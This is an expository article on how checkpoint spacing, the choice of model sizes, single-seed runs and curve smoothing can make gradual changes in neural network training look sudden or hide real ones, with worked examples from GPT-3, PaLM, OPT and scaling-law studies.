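# How checkpoint spacing, the choice of model sizes and curve smoothing create or hide sudden changes in deep learning

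## What gaps and smoothing do to a curve

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers in steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers) and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls each such update an "iteration". In a language model, the examples are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

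A large training run can take more than a million steps, and many researchers study what happens along the way, such as when a model starts to add correctly or whether some internal structure forms slowly or all at once. A transition is a change in a measured quantity that is fast compared with the whole range of training or of model size. A transient is a change that appears and then reverses. The most familiar example is the loss spike, a sudden rise in the training loss from which the run often recovers.

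Researchers measure a network only at separate points, so the shape of the plotted curve depends on where those points lie and how the plotting software connects or smooths them, as well as on the network.

### What a training run leaves behind

Each training step overwrites the network's weights, so earlier weights are lost unless the software saved a copy, called a checkpoint. Checkpoint spacing is the number of steps (or tokens) between consecutive evaluated checkpoints.

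Engineers save checkpoints mainly so that they can restart after a crash. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a language-model run on 504 graphics processors in which a save took between 18 and 31.7 seconds and the mean time between failures was 56.2 hours. The standard formula for the interval that loses the least time is √(2δM), where δ is the duration of a save and M is the mean time between failures. For this run it gives between 45 minutes and an hour, and the result does not depend on what the network is learning. The engineers actually saved every 2.2 hours in one phase and every 81.5 minutes in another.

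Researchers also sample across model sizes. A model family is a set of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Each additional size requires another full training run, so families are small. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. The term "emergent ability" comes from plots of performance against size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as an ability for which performance is near random up to some scale and well above random beyond it.

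Chance also affects the curve. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights, and runs that differ only in seed show how much those choices matter. Billa trained every model size with three seeds, and the step at which a model learned a hard arithmetic task typically varied between seeds by 300 to 3,600 steps. With one run per size, the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of chance, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) warns that single runs can mislead about the smallest model able to learn a task.

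### Saved, evaluated, plotted

A run's resolution consists of at least three numbers: how many checkpoints the run saved, how many of those someone evaluated, and how many points the plot shows. People tend to speak of them as one number.

A study may test only a small fraction of the available checkpoints. The developers of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, released a checkpoint roughly every 4 billion tokens over a run of about 6 trillion, which makes well over a thousand. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested 17 of them. They were looking for directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. They expected these directions to form early, so they chose ten checkpoints from the first 130 billion tokens and none between 2.97 and 5.93 trillion, a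 gap of about half the run. This was a sensible use of a limited budget, but a reader who knows only that OLMo-3 has very dense checkpoints would overestimate what the study could detect.

Studies of Pythia, a public model family with 154 saved checkpoints per model, involve similar choices. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses only checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart, from step 2,000 onward, which leaves out the dense early checkpoints. The paper describes these limits as protocol choices rather than limits of the data. It also reports that one checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model is wrong at the source, and masks every measurement that uses it.

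Some quantities can be recorded without saving a checkpoint. The software computes the training loss at every step anyway, so logging it takes almost no extra work. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) uses a log to decide which checkpoints to save. A first pass over each run logs loss, accuracy and the size of the weights every 100 steps, but saves no weights. A fixed rule then picks the interesting steps from the log, and the experiment retrains each run from its seed, saving the weights only at those steps. It aborts the run if a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights, doesn't match the first pass. This method recovers unsaved states for small networks, but it is hardly practical for a run of 6 trillion tokens.

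Plotting thins the record again through downsampling, which means drawing or storing only some of the logged points. A run with a million loss values has far more points than a screen has columns of pixels. This is the easiest of the three kinds of thinning to undo, because anyone who has the full log can redraw the curve.

### Three errors

A false transition is a gradual change that looks sudden because of how someone sampled or plotted it. A hidden transition is a real change, either fast or short-lived, that the sampling or plot does not show. A real, visible transition can also appear to happen at the wrong time.

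A gap between measurements that is wide enough to make a slow rise look like a jump can also hide a dip that begins and ends within it.

### How much of a rise fits into one gap

Take a quantity that climbs from 0 to 1 along the S-shaped logistic curve

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/s)),

where t₀ is the midpoint and the scale s sets how drawn-out the climb is. Getting from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4s. Two neighbouring checkpoints a distance Δ apart capture the largest share of the climb when they sit symmetrically around the midpoint, and that share is

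f(t₀ + Δ/2) − f(t₀ − Δ/2) = tanh(Δ/4s).

Suppose a metric rises along a logistic curve with a time scale of 250 steps, so that the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 1,100 steps. A gap of d steps between checkpoints then holds at most tanh(d/1,000) of the rise. With checkpoints every 100 steps, no gap holds more than 10%, and the plot shows a smooth slope. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, a single gap can hold 76%, and the plot shows a jump. If one of those checkpoints lands on the midpoint of the climb, the gaps on either side hold 48% each, and the plot shows two equal jumps.

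The formula also applies to model size if distance is measured on a logarithmic axis. If the sizes in a family are a factor of ten apart and an ability rises with a scale of a quarter of that distance, the largest share is again 76%.

Uneven checkpoint spacing can make the same process look gradual or abrupt depending on when it happens. Many schedules save densely at first and sparsely later, which looks tidy on a logarithmic axis. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained largely on program code, at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart in early training and between 5,000 and 91,000 steps apart afterwards. If some quantity climbed with a scale of 10,000 steps, one gap in the dense part of that schedule would contain at most 2.5% of the climb, while the widest gap near the end could contain 98%. To avoid this problem, Wilam compares only pairs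 of checkpoints that are about equally far apart, wherever they fall in training.

The formula can also be used to bound how long a change took. If 90% of a logistic rise falls inside one gap of 1,000 steps, then s was at most 170 steps and the climb from 10% to 90% took at most about 750. Without assuming a logistic shape, we can conclude only that a steadily rising quantity made 90% of its rise within 1,000 steps. The gap gives no lower limit, because a change that took one step and a change that took 500 can produce the same two points. Showing that a change was truly sudden therefore requires points inside the jump.

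### The odds of catching a transient

A transient that lasts d steps is visible only if a checkpoint lands in it. When checkpoints lie Δ steps apart and the transient starts at a random place relative to them, the probability of that is

min(1, d/Δ).

If checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, an event that lasts 300 steps has a 30% chance of appearing in one. Training three seeds raises the chance of catching it at least once to 66%, provided its timing varies independently between runs. If something in the schedule ties the event to the same step in every run, all three runs catch it or all three miss it, so the chance stays at 30%.

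A single checkpoint inside an event is also weak evidence, because one odd point looks like noise. In the OLMo-3 data, the effect of the flattery direction, on a scale where an outside model scores the text from 0 to 100, is +7 at 210 billion tokens, +42 at 415 billion and +22 at 1.25 trillion. The +42 might be a real peak, but it might equally be scatter, since the earlier readings range from about 7 to 21. The study tested only one of the about 250 released checkpoints between 210 billion and 1.25 trillion tokens, so testing more of them could settle the question. To guarantee three checkpoints inside an event, the spacing has to be no more than a third of the event's length, which means a checkpoint every 100 steps for the 300-step event.

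Rules that protect against noise make short events even harder to see. Billa counts a task as learned once accuracy stays at or above 50% for three consecutive checkpoints, which span two gaps. Up to step 10,000, the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an ability that lasts less than 200 steps can't count as learned. After step 50,000, they are 2,000 steps apart, and the minimum rises to 4,000 steps. This doesn't affect Billa's question, which is about lasting acquisition, but the same table isn't evidence that no ability was ever briefly present.

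Discarding some checkpoints from a dense set shows how much a result depends on their spacing. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) tracks the loss on labelled video across checkpoints to find wrong labels. On surgical recordings, detection scored 92.0 with every checkpoint, 89.1 with every second one and 85.7 with every tenth, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. Detection still works with fewer checkpoints because mislabelled content disturbs the loss over long stretches of training. According to the paper, dense sampling matters more for errors in the timing of events, whose effect on the loss depends more on the particular checkpoint.

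Thinning out checkpoints can also change the content of a result. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) breaks a network's movement through training into a few main directions, or modes. The five leading modes changed as the spacing between checkpoints grew. Their overlap with the modes found at a spacing of 100 steps, where 1 would mean no change, fell to 0.850 at 200 steps, 0.743 at 500 and 0.527 at 1,000. Some of the drop may be because the intervals used to rank the modes also lengthen with the spacing. The five modes still fitted with an R² above 0.9999 at the widest spacing, so a user could not have detected the change from the quality of the fit.

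### Wrong dates

The first checkpoint that shows a change comes after the change, so a date read from checkpoints is an upper bound and can be late by up to one full gap. In Billa's table, the model with 1.8 million parameters has learned the hardest multiplication task by step 54,000, and the one with 7.4 million has learned it by step 56,000. These are neighbouring checkpoints at that point in the schedule, so the true dates could be almost the same or almost 4,000 steps apart. The spread between seeds is of similar size, so the table doesn't show that the smaller model learned the task first.

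Gaps between checkpoints can make a curve's lows and peaks appear earlier or later than they really were. Billa also tracks a measure of how many dimensions the network's internal representations occupy, which collapses early and then recovers. Billa notes that coarser sampling can shift the estimated minimum by a few hundred steps because the true minimum may fall between checkpoints. This shift doesn't change the order of events when learning follows thousands of steps later, but if the minimum and the learning both occur between the same two checkpoints, the curve can't show which came first.

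Sometimes even the first checkpoint comes too late to show a structure forming. Wilam's earliest checkpoint was at 4.19 billion tokens, or 0.2% of training, and everything Wilam had expected to see forming had already formed by then. Measurement noise was small by comparison with the changes between checkpoints. In the densely sampled stretch, neighbouring checkpoints typically differed by 3.6 to 8.6 times the noise. Wilam concludes that the dating there is limited by checkpoint spacing rather than by the instrument.

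Checkpoint spacing and the test itself both limit how precisely the OLMo-3 study can date the directions for malice, flattery and rudeness. The directions first become usable at 12.6 billion tokens, and the test does not find them at 8.4 billion. No checkpoint was released between those two, so the public files cannot narrow the date further. The test also needs a model that writes coherent text, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues accept that the directions may exist before it can find them. They replicated the work on Apertus-8B, whose developers released a checkpoint only about every 210 billion tokens. If the directions formed after as few tokens there as in OLMo-3, the first released checkpoint came after about sixteen times as many tokens, too late to show when they formed.

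The measured time of a transition also depends on the rule used to identify it. In the runs that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* logged every 100 steps, accuracy dropped back below 95% long after it had first passed that level. Classifying each state by its current accuracy would have labeled those late states as pre-transition. Using the first time accuracy passed 95% instead changed the labels of 47 logged rows.

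### What smoothing does

Batches differ, so the raw loss jitters from step to step, and plotting software usually offers to smooth it. The common method is the exponential moving average (EMA), in which each plotted point mixes the previous smoothed value with the new raw one:

m(t) = α·m(t−1) + (1 − α)·x(t).

The closer α is to 1, the smoother the line. If the raw curve is flat except for a spike of height h that lasts k points, the smoothed curve peaks at

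h(1 − α^k).

A plain moving average over W points reduces a spike of height h that lasts k points to a height of hk/W, as long as the spike is no longer than the window. An exponential moving average (EMA) with α = 0.99 keeps 1% of the height of a one-point spike and about 10% of a ten-point spike, and a plain moving average over 100 points does nearly the same. If the loss jumps from 2.5 to 7.5 for a single logged point, the EMA rises to 2.55, a change smaller than the width of the line on most plots. If the loss stays at 7.5 for ten points, the EMA reaches 2.98, and after the loss returns to 2.5 it takes another 69 points to lose half of that rise. The EMA spreads the spike out without changing the area under it, so a short, tall spike becomes a long, low bump that peaks as the real spike ends.

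Smoothing delays a sustained change but does not reduce its eventual size. After a true step, in which the raw value changes from one point to the next and stays at the new level, the EMA has covered 1 − αⁿ of the distance after n points.

| α | One-point spike keeps | Ten-point spike keeps | Points until a true step shows at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 65% | about 22 |
| 0.99 | 1% | about 10% | about 229 |
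| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1% | about 2,301 |

The same filter that hides a spike also makes a sudden change look gradual and late, the opposite of what wide gaps do. A trailing moving average over 100 points turns a step into a straight ramp and reaches 90% of it after 90 points, while the EMA with α = 0.99 takes about 229, although the two shrink short spikes by almost the same amount. These figures count plotted points, so if the log holds one value for every ten training steps, 229 points are 2,290 steps.

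Smoothing is still useful for seeing slow trends. When noise is independent from point to point, an exponential moving average (EMA) with α = 0.99 reduces it to about 7% of its original size but eventually shows a lasting change at full size, so slow trends stand out about fourteen times more clearly. The same EMA reduces a one-point spike to 1% of its size, which makes the spike about seven times harder to distinguish from the noise. A change must last about eight points before smoothing makes it easier to see. W&B (Weights & Biases, a service that logs and plots training runs) offers both kinds of filter, corrects the earliest EMA values for a bias towards zero, and advises users to compare the smoothed line with the raw data.

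### When a flat curve counts as evidence

A smooth plotted curve is therefore no evidence that nothing sudden happened. Even an unsmoothed curve can hide abrupt changes, because the total loss is itself an average. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, point out that a model may learn many separate skills abruptly at different times while their combined loss declines smoothly. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops by 2, the average falls by only 0.002. Barez and colleagues conclude that even a flat derivative of the loss curve does not rule out a transition. They also warn that a sharp change in an overall score can arise from components that each changed gradually. A plateau can mislead too, since, as Google notes, the loss in deep learning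 sometimes stays nearly constant for many iterations before it falls.

A null result can be informative if someone has checked that the event would have been visible. Wilam tested whether the set of neurons that respond most strongly to a given piece of Python grammar ever stops changing during training, and found no such settling for any of 169 pieces. Wilam then added artificial settlings to the measured curves at five points in training and applied the same detection rule. The rule detected abrupt settlings in more than 99% of trials at every point. It detected gradual ones just as reliably up to 500 billion tokens, but detected none at 1 or 1.5 trillion, because the record ended before they were complete. The null result therefore rules out an abrupt settling between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, but not a gradual one that began late.

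## Arithmetic in GPT-3: a jump between two model sizes

GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI presented in 2020. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions in much the same way, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and ran all eight on the same tests. For the arithmetic test, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave each model 2,000 random problems of each type, phrased as questions such as "What is 98 plus 45?", and counted only exactly correct answers. In the main version of this test, called few-shot, the prompt began with 50 solved problems. Testing did not change the models' weights.

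| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 1.35% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 2.90% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 2.70% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 2.85% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 4.25% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 6.10% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.40% | 7.05% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 29.2% |

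Accuracy on three-digit addition rose by about 80 points across the GPT-3 family, and 72 of those points came between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. Three-digit subtraction went from under 10% to 94.2% between the same two models. The family has no model between these sizes, which differ by a factor of 13.5, while other neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. On a logarithmic axis, this gap is 36% of the family's whole size range.

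The ability was real. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems in the test and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, so the model can't have memorised many of the answers. Its mistakes also looked like errors in calculation, such as a forgotten carry. The table doesn't show how the ability grew between the two largest sizes.

Two-digit addition is more informative because the 13-billion-parameter model happens to fall in the middle of the rise. With 50 solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose by 43.6 points between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, then by another 44.5 points across the much wider gap between 13 and 175 billion. The apparent location of the jump depends on the prompt, though. The 13-billion model scored 73.0% with one example and 15.4% with none. The last gap accounts for 27% of the rise with one example,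 45% with 50 and 81% with none.

### How much the last gap could hold

The logistic formula from the previous section shows roughly how such a gap affects a gradual rise. Suppose accuracy climbs with a scale s of 0.25 decades of parameters, where a decade is a factor of ten. The climb from 10% to 90% then takes about 1.1 decades, an almost thirteenfold increase in model size that few people would call sudden. Because 4s is one decade, the largest share of the rise that fits between two neighbouring sizes is tanh(Δ), where Δ is their spacing in decades.

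If each model is twice the size of the one before, at most 29% of the rise in accuracy can fall between two consecutive models. Up to 81% can fall between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Without the 13-billion model, up to 89% can fall between 6.7 billion and 175 billion.

The value of 0.25 is an assumption, and GPT-3's scores constrain it only loosely. A logistic curve that levels off at 100% and passes through the two largest models' scores on three-digit addition has a scale of about 0.30 decades. On that curve, a model with 48 billion parameters, halfway between those two on a logarithmic axis, would have scored about 38%. The jump is therefore consistent with accuracy rising from 10% to 90% over a twentyfold increase in model size.

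The two scores are also compatible with a faster rise. The same curve implies 3.4% accuracy at 6.7 billion parameters, but the real model scored 0.9%, so accuracy rose more steeply just below 13 billion than the curve allows. If the odds of a correct answer had kept growing at the rate seen between 6.7 and 13 billion, accuracy would have reached 80% at about 39 billion parameters, and it would then have had to level off. An abrupt switch at 20 billion or at 150 billion would also produce the same two points in the table.

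The evidence of a fast change is better for two-digit addition. Accuracy made 44% of its total rise between two model sizes less than a factor of two apart, well above what a logistic curve with a scale of 0.25 decades permits. If the rise was logistic, its scale was at most 0.15 decades, and going from 10% to 90% of the rise took at most a 4.6-fold increase in model size, about a fifth of the family's size range on a logarithmic scale. Each size was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could account for part of the jump.

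### Thresholds that are really model sizes

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* turned observations like this into a general claim. It calls an ability emergent if performance jumps and nobody could have predicted the jump by extrapolating from smaller models. The paper compares this pattern to a phase transition and lists abilities from several model families, with the scale at which each emerged.

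That list gives a threshold of 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition and subtraction, and 175 billion for four- and five-digit problems. Both are sizes that OpenAI happened to train. Like a date read off checkpoints, each threshold is only an upper bound, and the true value can lie anywhere down to the size of the next smaller model. Five abilities in the list have a threshold of 175 billion, and some of them might well have been listed at 40 billion if OpenAI had trained a model of that size.

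Other families had even fewer sizes. Google's PaLM had three, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On MMLU, an exam with questions from 57 subjects, models with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even though this comparison combines three families, it leaves a sevenfold gap in size between the two groups.

A flat stretch of such a curve can also mislead. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 model performed at chance, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or the training objective was responsible. PaLM's performance later rose well above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters, without the changes they had suggested. The GPT-3 models didn't extend to large enough sizes to show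 this rise, and PaLM came in too few sizes to show how fast it was.

The paper itself says that thresholds are not fixed properties of abilities and that better data could lower them.

### The factor that needed more models

The best-known challenge to emergent abilities came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. They argue that a steady improvement can look sharp and unpredictable for three reasons:

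- The metric can distort it. Exact-match scoring, for instance, gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit.
- The test can have too few questions to measure the small accuracy of small models.
- The family can have too few large models.

They tested the effect of the metric by rescoring the same outputs with a measure that gives partial credit, and the curves became much smoother. They tested the effect of the number of questions by generating more of them, and found that even the smaller models did better than chance. GPT-3's original scores show why the number of questions matters. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.9% on three-digit addition, which is 18 correct answers out of 2,000. Always giving the most common sum would get about two right. With only 50 questions, a model of that accuracy would have a 64% chance of scoring exactly zero.

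Schaeffer and colleagues did not run a comparable test for the shortage of large models. None of the three predictions they checked on GPT-3 concerns the spacing of model sizes. In an appendix, they train small image classifiers on handwritten digits and create an artificial emergent ability by requiring several correct answers in a row. They remark that the effect is especially strong when model sizes are sampled sparsely, but they don't measure how much of it the sampling causes.

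The rescoring was largely limited to the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered outside users in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, a wider gap than in the original table. The rescored curves show that the models below the gap were already improving, which makes the largest model's success less surprising. The paper also describes the improvement as smooth and continuous, but between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters the only basis for this is the line that the plotting software drew to connect the two points.

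The paper's own mathematical model makes the importance of spacing clearer. It assumes that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, and that a model gets each of the L tokens of an answer right independently. Accuracy is then approximately

exp(−L·(N/c)^α),

where c is a constant and α is negative. On a logarithmic size axis, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 1.34/|α| decades. The length L drops out, because a longer answer moves the whole curve towards larger models without making it any steeper. For the climb to fit between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, |α| has to be at least 0.95, which means that the loss on these tokens falls almost in inverse proportion to model size. Across the climb it falls by a factor of 22. Measurements at the two ends of the gap can reveal whether the loss fell that far, but not whether it fell steadily.

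Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the emergent abilities reported earlier may be products of the analysis, but they do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. For arithmetic, they make a strong case that the choice of metric and the number of test questions can make improvement look sudden. The spacing of model sizes could plausibly have the same effect, but this is mostly untested.

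### A collection of tasks that jump

In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) selected 21 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200. They chose tasks on which PaLM's scores changed little between 8 and 62 billion parameters but rose suddenly at 540 billion, and added some on which even the largest model scored close to chance.

A set chosen this way will contain jumps whether or not anything sudden happened. Suppose that 200 abilities all rise gradually, with the same scale of 0.25 decades, and that their midpoints are spread evenly between 8 and 540 billion parameters on a logarithmic axis. About 43 abilities, twice as many as the set contains, would be below 10% of their final level at 62 billion and above 50% at 540 billion. The real tasks may not behave like this, but we can't tell from the fact that they were selected this way.

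Tay and colleagues built the set for a different purpose. They briefly continued training existing PaLM models on a mixture of objectives, including filling in missing stretches of text and predicting what comes next. They also let the models read the prompt in both directions. The extra training took 20,000 steps and about 0.16% more computation for the largest model, and about 1% more computation for the middle one. They called the resulting models U-PaLM.

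On several tasks, the jump moved to a smaller model. U-PaLM's scores for judging hypothetical situations, checking claims against evidence and picking out the metaphor that doesn't fit began to climb steeply at 62 billion parameters instead of 540 billion. On two tasks, following directions on a grid and naming shapes from drawing commands, the 8-billion U-PaLM beat the original 540-billion PaLM. Tay and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions suits these tasks. The gains were smaller at full size, where U-PaLM did better on 19 of the 21 tasks and the average rose from 64.3 to 67.7.

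An extra 1% of computation thus moved some apparent thresholds by a factor of almost nine in model size, which would be strange if the threshold measured how large a network must be to have the ability. However, the experiment doesn't reveal the shape of the rises, because U-PaLM has the same three sizes as PaLM. A rise that fell between 62 and 540 billion parameters now falls between 8 and 62 billion, with no model sizes tested in between.

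The results so far in this section concern models from 2020 to 2022, and newer models can do arithmetic at much smaller sizes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four newer models on simple addition and subtraction, using base versions with no extra training in arithmetic or in following instructions. Llama 3 answered every problem correctly at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. OLMo 2, with 7 billion, scored 99.0% on addition and 99.5% on subtraction, and Gemma 2, with 9 billion, scored 98.5% and 99.5%. The problems differ from GPT-3's, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but a model clearly needs far fewer than 175 billion parameters to add reliably, and the size at which GPT-3's accuracy jumped was specific to how it was built and trained.

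### Filling the gap with other families

Training the missing sizes of a large family is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing models instead. They collected 77 base models from 21 families, whereas a typical analysis of one open family has three to five sizes.

Models from different families can't be plotted on a single size axis, because a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters may outperform a poorly trained one with 30 billion. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced size with a measure of general capability. They gathered every model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual understanding, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences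 between models. The first combination accounted for almost 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first resembles an average of all the tests, the second emphasises reasoning, and the third emphasises programming.

Next they checked how these combinations relate to training compute, the total number of calculations that went into training a model, which they estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Within each family, the leading combination grew roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. Families differed in the slope and height of the line. In symbols, a model's capabilities S are approximately

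S ≈ θ·log C + ν,

where C is the compute, and θ and ν are specific to the family. The final step links capabilities to a harder task. If E is the model's error on that task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

ln(E / (1 − E)) ≈ β·S + a,

with the same β and a for all families. This is the logistic curve again, with capability on the horizontal axis. (The method needs compute only for checking the line within each family. It can also place a model such as GPT-4, whose developers never published the figure.)

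If 77 models were spread evenly over the range of sizes in GPT-3's family, neighbours would be 0.04 decades apart. At most 4% of a rise with a scale of 0.25 decades would then fall in any one gap, compared with up to 81% in GPT-3's widest gap. The 4% is a best case, because real models cluster in size.

Ruan and colleagues report that several abilities described as emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve once they pooled models to fill in the gaps. To test the curves as forecasts, they fitted them using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They report that these curves accurately predicted the results of the stronger models they had held out. The same method predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require a series of actions, from models weaker than GPT-3.5. It also predicted how much stronger models gain from writing out their reasoning before they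 answer. To guard against fitting the curves after the fact, Ruan and colleagues published them in advance and committed to checking them against future models. They also found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough to reproduce many of the results.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that small models provide no information about abilities that seem to appear only in large ones. It is weaker evidence about how suddenly a family acquires an ability as its models get larger, because the horizontal axis is a capability measure built from test scores instead of size or compute. If some of those scores jump at a certain size, so does the measure, and a task that jumps at the same size will look smooth when plotted against it. The straight lines within families are meant to rule this out, but many families have only a handful of models, and a straight line can fit three or four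 points well even if the growth between two of them was uneven. If a family has a wide gap between its two largest models, the behaviour inside the gap can only be inferred from other families.

A steep sigmoid can be smooth and still rise quickly, passing through every value between 10% and 90% while the model doubles in size. People who worry that a somewhat larger model might suddenly become able to do something dangerous would find a reliable forecast more reassuring than knowing that the curve was continuous. How early a forecast is possible depends on how precisely someone can measure low scores. Six scale lengths below its midpoint, a logistic curve is at 0.25%, or five correct answers in 2,000.

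### A jump score that depends on the number of sizes

With hundreds of tasks and several model families, researchers can't judge every curve by eye. The authors of BIG-bench defined a score called breakthroughness to find sudden improvements automatically, which Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce under the name "emergence score". For accuracies y₁ to yₙ, ordered by model size, it is

± (max y − min y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²).

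The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest score does. The numerator is the range of scores, and the denominator is the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. A curve that is flat almost everywhere and rises once has a large range and a tiny typical step, so the ratio is large.

The typical step, and therefore the score, depends on how many models there are. If performance rises in a straight line, by d from each size to the next, then n sizes give a range of (n − 1)·d and a typical step of d, so the score is n − 1. A perfectly steady improvement therefore scores 7 in a family of eight models but 3 in a family of four.

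The effect on a curved rise is much larger. The table below shows scores from one logistic curve with a scale of 0.25 decades, sampled at evenly spaced sizes across four decades, with one size at the midpoint.

| Number of sizes | Factor between neighbours | Score of the logistic rise | Score of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 8 |
| 17 | 1.8 | 44.8 | 16 |

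The underlying curve is the same in every row, but its score grows fifteenfold as more models fill in the flat ends of the curve. This happens because most steps become tiny, which shrinks the median step. With five sizes, the curve scores lower than a straight line.

With three sizes, which is all PaLM had, the score fails because it ranks the most abrupt change possible below steady growth. Three sizes give only two steps, and the median of two numbers is their mean. If the first step is zero and the second contains the whole rise, the score is √2, or about 1.4. A straight line scores 2, the highest possible score.

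The score for GPT-3's two-digit addition is 33 with all eight model sizes but 13 with only the four that Schaeffer and colleagues could query, even though a plot of those four looks more abrupt. For three-digit addition, the score falls from 321 to 228. Scores therefore can't be safely compared between families with different numbers of models, even on the same task. It would be fairer to use the same set of sizes for every family, or to divide each score by n − 1, where n is the number of models, though dividing corrects the score only when performance follows a straight line.

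Schaeffer and colleagues used the score to test which of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics produce apparent emergence, and found at most five. They treated a high score only as a hint, so they also checked a list of emergent abilities that another researcher had labelled by hand. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases on that list. The hand labels don't depend on the score's formula, but the researcher who made them was still looking at curves with few points.

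### Checkpoints in place of missing sizes

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied six sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta: 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion parameters. All six were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The 30-billion model narrows the last gap to a factor of 5.8, which can still hold 64% of a rise with a scale of 0.25 decades. Xia and colleagues also had checkpoints from the training of every model, which supply many more intermediate points.

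To compare checkpoints of different models, they used perplexity on held-out text, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower values mean better predictions. They measured accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, with two solved examples in each prompt. The accuracy curves of the different model sizes largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity, so a small model and a large one with the same perplexity were about equally accurate on average. When accuracy was plotted against training steps or tokens, the larger models were consistently ahead.

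Because of this overlap, a checkpoint can stand in for a missing model size. As it trains, the 175-billion-parameter model passes through every level of perplexity between that of the final 30-billion-parameter model and its own final level, and its checkpoints show how accuracy changes along the way. The substitution is only as good as the overlap, because a checkpoint from partway through training is not the same as a fully trained smaller model.

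Xia and colleagues selected 12 tasks on which the accuracy of finished models rises steadily with model size and 6 on which it jumps. But accuracy on those 6 tasks grew smoothly over the course of training. They conclude that performance mostly looks smooth when measured with a more gradual metric or at more checkpoints. They also found no abrupt change in anything else they measured.

Although the curve is smooth, average accuracy on the six tasks still rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8. At about the same point, the gap in probability between correct and incorrect options began to widen in the 30- and 175-billion-parameter models. Before then, both kinds of option had become more probable together. With the checkpoints included, the curve for these tasks bends and then climbs quickly instead of jumping.

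Averaging over six tasks can smooth out separate jumps, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may conceal patterns in individual tasks. They also plotted each task individually, but accuracy on a single task fluctuated considerably from one checkpoint to the next, which would make a short jump hard to tell from a gradual rise. All the OPT models shared their data and objective, so perplexity may work less well as a common axis for model families that differ in either. Xia and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show how a model comes to write out the correct sum of two three-digit numbers.

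## One training run per model size: jumps caused by chance

OpenAI trained each size of GPT-3 once, and most studies of model size still do the same. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls single runs standard in such studies and justifies them in the usual way, on the grounds that the evidence comes from a regular trend across many models and that an early estimate put the difference in loss between seeds at only about 0.02 nats (units of loss computed with natural logarithms). This reasoning is reasonable for the loss, but less so for a specific ability if two runs that differ only in seed can end up with very different scores.

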